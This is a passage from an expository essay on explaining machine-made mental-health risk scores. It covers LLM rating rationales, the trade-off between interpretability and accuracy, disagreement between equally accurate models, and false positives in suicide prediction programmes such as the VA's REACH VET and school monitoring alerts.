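These tools need access to a model's internal activity, which a clinic that rents a commercial model doesn't have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions for popular open models, so a developer using one of those models could try them. For now, the tools are better suited to an auditor looking for reasons missing from a rationale than to Ana, who would have to decide whether to trust one machine-written text about another.

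### Quotations that the scored person can correct

The best argument for rationales is that they can be checked, even if they aren't faithful. Li and colleagues designed their prompt so that a reviewer could trace each rating to a remark in the transcript and the question that led to it. Software can check that the person said the quoted words. The person scored can check the rest, often better than anyone else can. The four rules in EviDial all concern matters Ana is an authority on: whether she was talking about herself, which weeks she meant, what her remark covered, and whether she took it back.

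Anyone can answer a quotation, for example by saying "That was about my mother", which isn't true of a figure for location entropy. If the explanation quotes Ana's words "I've hardly slept since I started nights", she can point out that the night shifts explain the lack of sleep, and her doctor needs no technical knowledge to understand her. Pozzi's worry about scores displacing a patient's testimony also has less force when the evidence is the patient's own words.

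Accurate quotations can still mislead, because a model can pick ten gloomy sentences from a cheerful conversation. Ana should therefore be able to see the whole transcript, and a fair rationale would also quote what counts against the rating. It would list the symptoms that nobody asked about, without presenting silence as a denial. EviDial suggests that this list would be long for some interviews. Many of the gaps could be filled by asking about those symptoms.

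The developer can then use Ana's corrections to test the rationale's faithfulness by adding them to the transcript and having the model rate it again, several times if its scores vary from run to run. If adding her explanation about the night shifts lowers the score to 7, the sleep loss cited in the rationale probably did contribute to the 16. If she has answered every reason in the rationale and the score is still 16, either the model failed to take her corrections into account or something the rationale left out was enough to produce the score. In either case, her doctor has no stated grounds for preferring the 16 to her own 6.

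## Whether explainability costs accuracy, and how equally accurate models disagree

Attributions and rationales are attempts to explain a model that nobody can follow. A developer could avoid the problem by scoring Ana with a model simple enough to follow. The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate, so Ana would get an explanation but a worse score.

### What the trade-off amounts to

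Suppose a developer could find the most accurate of all possible models for a task, and also the most accurate one that a person can follow. The price of interpretability would then be:

cost = accuracy of the best model of any kind − accuracy of the best interpretable model

Restricting the choice to interpretable models can't raise the best achievable accuracy, because the best interpretable model is also available when any model is allowed. The dispute is about how much accuracy the restriction loses. In practice, developers have only the models they managed to train on limited data. A complex model can fit the quirks of that data and then do worse than a simple one on new people, so the restriction sometimes improves measured accuracy.

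Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of hospital admissions, on which Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a 2018 credit scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, yet interpretable models predicted just as well. Rudin also describes a list of three rules, using age, sex and past offences, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. This second example is weaker because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque mostly because its owner keeps it secret, so matching its accuracy doesn't show how well the best complex model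 would do.

The cost formula also assumes that the data are fixed, but developers can change them. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the data, then correcting them. Similarly, if the developers of Ana's app read a formula that counts sleep only between dusk and dawn, they might notice that it will misjudge everyone who works nights.

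Why should accurate, interpretable models exist at all? Rudin's answer relies on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Data are finite, so many quite different models may fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some model that a simple one can closely imitate, and the simple one then belongs to the set too. The argument gives a reason for optimism and no guarantee, and Rudin accepts that the simple model may be hard to find. One way of searching is to minimise:

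share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the developer will give up one percentage point of training accuracy to remove one rule.

### Twenty-five million visits

Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, tested the trade-off between explainability and accuracy on suicide risk. They used health records from 25.8 million mental health visits by about three million people in seven American health systems. The simplest model, an existing logistic regression, added up no more than 100 weighted predictors and converted the total into a probability. The complex models used about 1,500 predictors, many describing the timing and frequency of diagnoses, prescriptions and appointments over the previous five years. An ensemble averaged the predictions of a random forest, a neural network and a second regression.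 The table gives each model's AUC for the 90 days after a visit.

| Model | Attempts after a specialty visit | Attempts after a general medical visit | Deaths after a specialty visit | Deaths after a general medical visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler regression | 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 0.812 |
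| Full ensemble | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.836 |

The ensemble gained 0.010 for attempts after a specialty visit, so it would rank about one more pair of visits in a hundred correctly. The gains for deaths were larger, at 0.014 and 0.020, although the random forest alone did worse than the simpler regression.

Whether a difference of 0.010 is negligible depends on how people use the scores. When each model flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of visits, the regression caught 16.0% of all visits followed by an attempt and the ensemble caught 18.2%, partly because the ensemble flagged slightly more visits. The regression also overestimated the risk in its top group, predicting attempts after 14.9% of visits when the actual figure was 10.4%. The ensemble predicted 12.3% for its top group, where the actual figure was 11.1%. A patient who is told a percentage has reason to care about the size of the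 overestimate, though a developer can often correct it without changing the type of model.

Two features of the study favour the simpler model. Shortreed and colleagues tested it on data that included some of the visits used to train it, which they couldn't remove, so the results may slightly overstate its accuracy. Experts had also put a lot of work into choosing and defining the predictors, so the inputs already contained much of the complexity that a neural network might otherwise have had to discover.

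*Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death* (Chen, Zhang-James and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from Swedish data. The study used 541,300 visits to psychiatric care by patients aged 18 to 39, with 425 predictors from national registers, including income, criminal convictions and illness in the family. Four types of model performed almost equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that future researchers with the same predictors could use only the regression. Shortreed and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.872 for a Swedish regression with 100 predictors and 0.875 for the best ensemble, though elsewhere they put the difference at 0.006. Adding the other registers to the medical records made a larger difference, raising the ensemble's AUC from 0.86 to 0.88.

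### Later tests do not all agree

Several newer studies support the same conclusion on smaller samples. *Investigating the role of mental health and lifestyle behaviours* compares logistic regression with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, on suicidal behaviour in adolescents. XGBoost's AUC was higher by 0.004 for suicidal thoughts, 0.005 for plans and 0.015 for attempts. *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model* covers current depressive symptoms in people with a chronic lung disease, an outcome closer to a severity score. No advanced model did meaningfully better than regression, perhaps because there were only a few predictors. In *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, which studied young people with depression, a combination of two simpler methods, one of them a form of regression,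 held up best on independent data. Deep learning and random forests lost accuracy on that data, which is consistent with overfitting.

Two other studies found that interpretable models were substantially less accurate. *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* (Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues, 2026) used structured records from 32,661 patients in Catalonia, the kind of data on which Rudin expects interpretable and complex models to perform about equally. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.844 and gradient boosting 0.958. The boosted model also found 86% of the patients with suicidal behaviour, compared with 73% for regression, and raised fewer false alarms. A single decision tree reached 0.910, closing more than half of the gap. So part of the advantage came from allowing predictors to interact, which a small tree can do while staying readable. The most influential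 predictors included corticosteroids and two psychiatric drugs. If patients received some of those drugs after an attempt, the flexible models were partly recognising past attempts, which is easier than forecasting future ones.

Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning*, object to relying on AUC when the outcome is rare, because AUC covers the whole ranking, while a clinic can act only on the top of it. They measured the share of flagged people who had died by suicide, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the cases. On this measure, XGBoost did significantly better than regression when they compared people in Maryland who had died by suicide with living hospital patients (0.667) and with living people who had commercial insurance (0.558). When the comparison group had died of other causes, the two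 methods scored about the same (0.251 and 0.249). XGBoost may have done better in the first two comparisons because it is better at using differences between the records of dead and living people that are unrelated to suicide. Those differences wouldn't help a clinic decide which living patients to call.

These results rule out a general law in either direction. A company should therefore try an interpretable model on the same data before saying that its app has to be opaque. Rudin proposes requiring companies that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives, so that others can judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the opacity.

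### Speech, text and models that name the symptoms first

Health records are already divided into diagnoses and prescriptions, but a recording of Ana's voice is a long series of sound measurements, none of which means anything to her. We can't tell from the American or Swedish results how much accuracy a readable model would lose on such recordings. But Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and perform about as well as the opaque networks they came from. For text about depression, the symptoms on the questionnaire are the natural equivalents of the sparrow's head.

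Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, built a model of this kind to tell Reddit users with depression from other users:

1. They wrote patterns for each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, such as "can't sleep", and collected posts that matched. They removed posts that were cheerful, hypothetical, negated or about somebody else.
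2. They trained nine detectors on these posts, one per symptom.
3. The detectors gave each of a user's posts nine symptom scores.
4. A second model, which saw only those scores, decided whether the user was depressed.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the symptom model with BERT, a language model that could use anything in the posts. BERT did better when they trained and tested both models on the same collection. On one collection, which took its depressed users from a depression forum and the others from a general question forum, BERT's AUC was 0.98 and the symptom model's was 0.92. When they trained both models on that collection and tested them on a different one, BERT's AUC fell to 0.66 and the symptom model's to 0.78. The symptom models also did better in most of the other transfers between collections. Nguyen and colleagues think BERT had learned shortcuts, such as the topics people discuss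 on each forum. When they gave the symptom model one extra score that it could use for anything, it did better on the collection it was trained on and worse on others.

So the same constraint can reduce accuracy in one test and increase it in another. The transfer results are more relevant to a clinic because its patients will differ from the training data. However, moving from one part of Reddit to another is a small change compared with moving from Reddit to a clinic.

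The symptom scores also limit how unfaithful an explanation can be. The second model isn't given the topic of a post, so the topic can affect the verdict only by changing a symptom score. But the symptom detectors are themselves opaque, and some are poor. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect detector, were 0.87 for eating problems, 0.64 for sleep and 0.54 for loss of interest. A typical mistake was labelling "I completely lost my interest in him" as loss of interest in life, which a user who saw the label could correct immediately.

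*Semantic Similarity Models for Depression Severity Estimation* (2022) describes a model that estimates the severity of each symptom by comparing a user's sentences with reference sentences already labelled by severity. It assigns the level with the most matches. One user had written about being unable to get back to sleep after waking. The model assigned level 2 for sleep problems, but the user had chosen level 1. The evidence was relevant and easy to check, but the severity was wrong. The annotators in the PTSD audit had the same difficulty with severity.

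### Can a layperson follow 100 predictors?

The simpler model in the American study is simple only by comparison. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can hold seven things in mind at once, give or take two, and Shortreed and colleagues note that even logistic regression becomes complex as predictors accumulate. Still, anyone with the weights can calculate exactly what each predictor added to a patient's total, and what the total would have been if that predictor had a different value. This calculation needs no sampling and avoids SHAP's problems with interactions. A doctor could show a patient the five largest contributions, and they would accurately reflect the formula.

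The patient could still misunderstand them, because predictors that go together can share out their weights in many ways. Suppose an app counts short nights (N) and nights with phone use after midnight (P) over two weeks, and that for almost every user the two numbers are the same. Here are three invented formulas:

| Formula | Typical user: N = 6, P = 6 | Night nurse with her phone in a locker: N = 12, P = 0 |
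|---|---|---|
| 4 + N | 10 | 16 |
| 4 + P | 10 | 4 |
| 4 + 1.5N − 0.5P | 10 | 22 |

Each formula is about as simple as a model can be, and they are equally accurate for typical users. But in the third, using a phone after midnight lowers the score. A user who took this as a fact about depression, rather than about the formula, would be badly misled. Chen and colleagues warn similarly that the sign of a weight in their regression doesn't show whether a predictor raises or lowers the risk of suicide, because the sign depends on which other predictors are in the model. Kitchen and colleagues found that a penalised regression ranked the predictors differently from their other models, probably because of how it handles overlapping predictors.

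The names of predictors can mislead as well. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, followed a team at a Dutch psychiatric institution. The records contained nothing on the quality of the therapeutic relationship, so the team substituted the number of main practitioners a patient had during a hospital stay. The team knew this substitute was crude, but a patient whose explanation mentioned a "poor therapeutic relationship" wouldn't know that it might mean only that the ward had changed its rota.

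The same team chose a complex ensemble for its accuracy. When the team presented it to clinicians, the clinicians said they needed to know why a patient's risk was high. One line from a team meeting sums up the request: "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason". The team had to plan a dashboard to explain a model it had already built, and one member took extra training to do this.

A statistician can interpret a regression with 100 correlated predictors, but a layperson can follow only part of it, which someone has to choose and put into plain language. Rudin's example of a readable model is much smaller. It has five yes-or-no items about age and past arrests, each adding or subtracting one point, and a line that converts the total into a risk. Hospitals already use many scores like this. The algorithm that produced Rudin's example also helped one of Rudin's collaborators with a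 screening scale for adult ADHD, so mental health scores can take this form. None of the large comparisons above tested a model that small.

### Equally accurate models, opposite verdicts

If the app flags everyone who scores 10 or more, the first formula flags the night nurse and the second doesn't. We can't choose between them on accuracy, because they give the same result for almost everybody else. This is predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models classify the same person differently. Rudin was hopeful because a large Rashomon set makes it more likely that one of the good models is readable, but a large set also means that many good models may disagree about an individual.

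How much they can disagree depends on how often they are wrong. If two models give different yes-or-no verdicts on someone, exactly one of them is right, so:

share of people they disagree about ≤ error rate of the first + error rate of the second

Two models that are each correct for 95% of people can disagree about at most 10% of them. If each is correct for 75%, they can disagree about up to half. Models that score severity in mental health often have accuracy near 75%, so two equally accurate models could disagree about many of the people they score.

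*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* measures how much of this possible disagreement occurs among real models. Baihan Lin had 11 openly available language models rate 189 interviews in different ways. Lin used five wordings of the request, ranging from filling in the PHQ-8 questionnaire for the participant to answering as the participant. The model read either the whole conversation or only the participant's side. It either rated eight symptoms, using one of three answer formats and one of two scoring methods, or gave a total directly, using one of two scoring methods. Combining the five wordings with these eight rating methods gives 40 versions of the task for each model and each view of the interview, or 11 × 2 × 40 = 880 raters. Lin compared their scores with the participants' own PHQ-8 scores.

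For the scores that summed the eight symptoms, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Counting every component that involves participants raises their share to only 31%. These shares depend on which raters Lin included, and some of the models were very small, but the order stayed the same in several narrower selections of raters.

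One participant had a PHQ-8 score of 5, close to Ana's 6 on the PHQ-9. Half of the 880 raters put this person at 10 or above. No participant got the same verdict from every rater. Among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two picked at random disagreed on an average of 40% of participants. The figure was again 40% in 86 interviews that Lin had set aside to confirm the results.

Most of this disagreement arose because some raters were much harsher than others. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had nearly the same AUC in their typical versions, but would have treated 100 people like these participants very differently:

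| Per 100 people, 30 of whom score 10 or more on the PHQ-8 | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Of the 30, correctly flagged | 16 | 29 |
| Of the other 70, wrongly flagged | 8 | 51 |
| Correct verdicts in total | 78 | 48 |

At least 56 of the 100 would get opposite verdicts. The last row also shows that these models are equally accurate only at ranking people. AUC does not depend on where the threshold is set, so a company could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.80 for a product that flags four people in five.

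Trivial choices could change the results just as much. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85. Telling the models to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent typically lowered the share by 27 points. EviDial found that interviews often don't cover a symptom, which helps explain why that instruction matters so much.

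Lin also had each rater flag the same number of participants, starting from its highest scores, to separate harshness from real disagreement about people. Two raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 still disagreed on whether to flag 18% of participants, and one did not flag about 30% of the people the other flagged. This disagreement is closer to predictive multiplicity in the strict sense, and changing the threshold cannot remove it.

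### What a faithful explanation omits

Suppose Ana's app gives a perfectly faithful explanation of her score of 16, naming short sleep and long days at home and how much each contributed. The explanation would still omit one reason for her score, the developer's choice of model. Another model with the same accuracy might have scored her at 8, with an equally faithful explanation of why she is fine. Attributions and counterfactuals wouldn't reveal this, because both explain only the model in use.

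Ana needs that information to decide how seriously to take the score. If nearly every good model flags someone, the flag reflects something in that person's data. The models may still all be wrong, and in Lin's study the raters did share some departures from the questionnaire. If the models split evenly, the flag mostly reflects the developer's choice of model. Lin recommends rating with several defensible versions and reporting how often they disagree. For Ana, the app could add one sentence that she would understand more easily than a Shapley value: "We tested 20 versions of this model that work about equally well, and 11 of them would have flagged you."

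Interpretable models can also disagree, as the three formulas show, but their disagreements are easier to settle. The nurse's doctor can see that one formula counts short nights and another counts phone use, and that neither suits someone who works nights with her phone in a locker. With two opaque models, the doctor would have only the scores, 16 and 4. Rudin treats the variety of good models as an advantage because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them, but this helps only if they choose before they know whom it will flag.

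### Psychiatrists disagree too

An obvious reply is that patients have never had a single correct rater. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same recorded interviews and disagreed about them, and later work that found poor agreement on most diagnoses. When doctors explain a diagnosis, they don't usually tell the patient that another doctor might have given a different one. On this view, it is unfair to demand more of software.

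The comparison is fair, but its result is unknown here because no clinicians rated Lin's transcripts. Psychiatrists also treated their disagreement as a fault and responded with explicit criteria and structured interviews. Training can make raters very consistent, as it did for the two graduate students who rated PTSD interviews, but consistent raters can still make the same mistakes. Patients also know that a doctor is giving an opinion and that they can ask for a second one. A number on a phone looks more like a measurement, and few people would think to ask for another model's score.

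In practice, developers can repair much of the disagreement with a little extra data. Lin took 40 participants whose PHQ-8 scores were known and adjusted each rater's threshold until the rater flagged about the right share of them. On the remaining participants, the share of correct verdicts rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between two raters fell from 40% to 20%. A clinic could collect 40 questionnaires in a few weeks. Lin added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory, but it gave nearly the same figures in the 86 new interviews.

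After the repair, two raters still disagreed about one person in five. Using 80 questionnaires instead of 40 didn't help, because moving a threshold changes how many people a rater flags but not the order in which it ranks them. The other ways of recalibrating that Lin tried all improved accuracy, but lower disagreement sometimes came with more missed cases. One rule reduced disagreement to 16%, but the typical rater then found only 42% of the people who scored 10 or more. Another, designed to keep finding most of those people, found 78% and left disagreement at 27%. The corrections also didn't always carry over to a new setting. When Lin subtracted each rater's average error in the first interviews from its scores in the new ones, the typical share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% of those participants had scored 10 or more.

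The models Lin tested were small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. Larger models ranked people better and their versions agreed more, so the strongest current models may do better on both. But even among the largest models tested, the share of people flagged varied by tens of percentage points between versions.

Developers could also combine the recalibrated raters by majority vote, which was right about 78% of participants, compared with 75% for a single rater. If the app gave a verdict only when at least 80% of the raters agreed, it would give one for 71% of participants and be right about 86% of those. But the people left without a verdict were disproportionately those who had scored 10 or more, so the app would have no verdict for many of the people it was meant to find. It would need another way to assess them, and the obvious one is the questionnaire,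 which Ana has already filled in.

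## False positives and what a flagged person can be told

A flag can be wrong even when every good model agrees on it. How often flags are wrong depends on how accurate the model is and what share of the people it scores are ill.

### From accuracy to the chance that a flag is right

Developers usually report sensitivity and specificity, the shares of ill and well people whom a model classifies correctly. Ana needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are ill, because she already knows that the app has flagged her. It also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all scored people who have the condition, or who will have the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94% scores 10,000 people:

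| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 3,000 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 120 | 1,800 |
| Of these, missed | 80 | 1,200 |
| People wrongly flagged | 588 | 420 |
| All flagged people | 708 | 2,220 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 81% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns. When the outcome is rare, though, 9,800 people don't have it, and wrongly flagging 6% of them produces far more flags than correctly flagging 60% of the other 200. In general:

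predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The likelihood ratio makes this calculation quicker. It is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity, which for this model is 0.60 / 0.06 = 10. A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by 10. At a base rate of 2%, the odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, which is a probability of 20/118, or 17%.

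Screening for a common present illness is very different from predicting a rare event. Depression can easily affect 30% of people who seek help, while suicide attempts within a few months are rare even among psychiatric patients. Even among the riskiest 1% of the specialty visits that Shortreed and colleagues studied, only about 11% preceded an attempt.

Even when the base rate is high, most of a poor model's flags can be wrong. In Baihan Lin's comparison of language models, where the base rate was also 30%, flags from Qwen2.5 7B had a predictive value of 67%. Flags from the much harsher Mistral 7B were right only 36% of the time, barely more than the 30% expected from picking people at random.

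All these figures are averages across users, and they may not apply to Ana, who works nights. If her app flags nearly everyone who works nights, whether or not they are depressed, the likelihood ratio for night workers is close to 1, and a flag barely changes the chance that Ana is depressed. The company could still truthfully advertise a predictive value of 81% for its users as a whole.

### Fifty-three studies of suicide and self-harm

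*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The pooled AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, sensitivity from 45% to 82%, and specificity from 91% to 95%. Predictive values were between 6% and 17%.

The 82% sensitivity comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select people who have harmed themselves and compare them with people who haven't. This design tends to overstate accuracy. It also makes the outcome look common, because researchers decide how many cases to include. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, sensitivity was 45% or 46%, so the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die.

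Spittal and colleagues also calculated what a flag would mean in different groups. The table uses a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results of 6.5 to 9.9.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
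| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

Even the larger numbers are too high for a clinic deciding whom to call this week. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. At the four-week rate, the same model's predictive value drops from 41% to about 18%.

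Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment, and that they do no better than older risk scales. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm, treat the risk factors that can be changed, and provide aftercare that has been shown to work. The evidence is weak in places, since only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. But bias in such studies more often makes a model look better than worse, so better studies may not find the models more accurate.

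Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about models for adolescents. Their review, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, pooled 42 studies, found a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts, and called the results promising. Only five of the studies had tested a model on outside data. The review also pooled sensitivity and specificity rather than predictive value, so its results could hold even if most flagged teenagers never attempt suicide.

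### The case for using the flags anyway

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that whether a predictive value is too low depends on what will happen to the people flagged. If the help is harmless and has other benefits, false alarms may not matter much. They cite an economic model of American primary care that estimated how accurate flags must be to justify their cost. For a phone call and a safety plan (a written list of steps to take in a crisis), the predictive value, or share of flags that prove correct, had to be only 0.8% for suicide attempts or 0.07% for deaths. For cognitive behavioural therapy, it had to be 1.7% or 0.2%.

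Many existing models easily exceed those thresholds. Even the 0.10% for the general population would justify a phone call, if phone calls work as well as assumed. Spittal and colleagues discuss the same economic model and object that most future cases fall below a high threshold. Those people won't be offered help that could have benefited them.

Flagging can also identify people whom other methods miss. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that among patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 72% of suicides were by people whose answer to the PHQ-9 question about self-harm had raised no concern. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the VA's prediction model identified veterans whom the VA's other methods had missed.

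Seyedsalehi and Fazel also prefer to give clinicians a probability instead of a label, because a threshold can separate two people with almost the same risk and group together people with very different risks. Their example is OxSATS, an 11-item calculator that Fazel helped develop, which estimates the chance of suicide in the year after self-harm. A probability is easier to explain honestly than "high risk" if it is calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the people given a risk of 3% have the outcome. They know of no trial that has tested whether any suicide prediction model improves care.

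The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they compare prediction with different alternatives. A hospital can offer a proper assessment to everyone who comes in after harming themselves, so it has little need to predict which of them will do it again. A health system with six million patients can't phone them all every month, so it has to choose whom to call, and using a weak model may work better than choosing by chance or habit.

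### Phone calls, police visits and compulsory care

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one case. Let p be the chance that a person has the condition, C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and C_FN the cost of a missed case. Flagging someone risks an average cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not flagging them risks p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore better when:

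p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains that if missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, doctors should operate when the chance of cancer is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. The calculation also works in reverse. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the same way, a company that flags people at a 1% risk is implicitly treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

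The right threshold depends on what happens after the flag. The costs in this table are invented, but their order is hard to dispute:

| What happens after a flag | How bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A supportive phone call | 99 times as bad | 1% |
| An unannounced police visit | 4 times as bad | 20% |
| Compulsory admission to hospital | equally bad | 50% |

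An unnecessary phone call takes a few minutes and may cause some worry. A police visit can frighten and humiliate people, and compulsory care takes away their freedom. Of the 708 people flagged at a base rate of 2%, 120 are flagged correctly and 588 are false alarms. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, police visits would prevent 120 × 4 = 480 units and cause 588, so they would do more harm than good. Phone calls would prevent 120 × 99 = 11,880 units and cause 588. Whether the model is accurate enough therefore depends on what its flags are used for.

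If a missed case were more than about 115 times as bad as an unnecessary call, it would be better to ignore the model and call all 10,000 people, because 80 of those without a flag will also have the outcome. Spittal and colleagues have this situation in mind for self-harm patients.

Failing to make a phone call does only as much harm as the call would have prevented. If calls rarely prevent suicide, the threshold for making them should be higher than the horror of suicide alone suggests. A false alarm mainly affects Ana, while an organisation that misses a suicide may be blamed for it, so organisations have a reason to set thresholds lower than the people they score would choose. Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that patients and clinicians weigh these errors differently, and that the threshold for admission might reasonably be higher for someone with plenty of support at home.

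The formula takes a probability, and Ana's score of 16 isn't one. Before her app's developers can use the formula, they have to find out what fraction of people with her score have depression.

### Six thousand veterans a month

Since 2017, the VA's REACH VET program has scored patients' health records every month and flagged the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk of suicide. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) describes the original model as a regression with 61 variables, including recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, diagnoses and certain medications. A coordinator at each hospital receives the names and works with clinicians, who contact the veterans and draw up safety plans with them. An official told Congress that a person always contacts the veteran or first decides whether contact is necessary, according to Nextgov/FCW's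 *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025).

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients:

| Outcome within 30 days | Flagged patients with the outcome | Predictive value | Share of all cases that the model missed |
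|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 3.4 | 0.054% | 98.1% |
| Suicide or attempted suicide | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

The figure of 0.054% is low partly because only about 180 patients died by suicide each month. Even a perfect model that flagged 6,300 people couldn't have had a predictive value above 2.8%. But the flagged patients died by suicide at about 19 times the rate of the others, so a flag was often correct as a sign of raised risk, even when the veteran survived the month. Such a veteran is a false positive only if the flag is read as a forecast of suicide rather than as a statement that the risk is well above average.

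McCarthy, who works on the REACH VET program at the VA, reports that flagged veterans completed more appointments, made more safety plans, and had fewer emergency visits and documented suicide attempts. Harris and colleagues put the reduction in the probability of a documented attempt at 5%. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, compared flagged veterans with those just below the threshold, before and after the program began. They found no association between the program and fewer deaths, from suicide or from all causes, over periods of up to two years. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, since it would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicide risk.

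The VA's head of suicide prevention told Government Executive that the conversations have no script but would go something like "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide". The clinician then offers resources and asks for the veteran's views. In an early check at one VA facility, most clinicians reached out to the veterans on their list, but only 7% told them that a model had identified them as high-risk.

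Telling a veteran only that they are at "elevated risk" is accurate, but it leaves out how high the risk is, so they could imagine almost any number. Based on the figures from 2018, about 95 in 100 flagged veterans would neither attempt suicide nor die by it in the following month.

Government Executive cites an investigation by The Fuller Project, which found that the original model gave more weight to being a white man than to risk factors that mainly or only affect women. A full explanation would have been awkward for some veterans because it would have had to include their race and sex, which they can't change and which reveal little about how they were doing.

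The VA switched to a new model in June 2025, so the figures from 2018 don't describe today's flags. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new model identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. The model combines several methods and uses 650 predictors, including facts about the area where a veteran lives. This probably makes a flag harder to explain to a veteran than before, even if the flag is more often right.

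### Alerts about schoolchildren

Some American schools use software that scans what students write and search for, and alerts staff to signs of danger. An Associated Press analysis, reported by Fortune (2025), covers ten months of alerts that one such company, Gaggle, sent to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Officials there dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts as nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework.

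That puts the predictive value at a little over a third. This isn't comparable with the VA's much lower figure, because an alert counted as right if a school official thought it deserved attention, which is a much lower bar than a suicide attempt. A false alarm can also do much more harm. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten said they flagged students automatically with AI, but only six mentioned a team of people who reviewed the flags. Two offered a crisis service whose staff could contact the police at their own discretion.

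A false alarm about a student can therefore end in a police visit or a compulsory psychiatric examination. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told reporters that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. This is a lawyer's impression, not a measured rate, but it is a reason to treat a false alarm as more harmful than brief embarrassment.

Students and parents can rarely find out how often the alerts are wrong, because the companies don't release those figures and schools don't always collect their own. The Lawrence Journal-World reports that students in Lawrence have sued the district in federal court, alleging that it searches everyone's work without suspicion of wrongdoing.

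### A faithful explanation of a false flag

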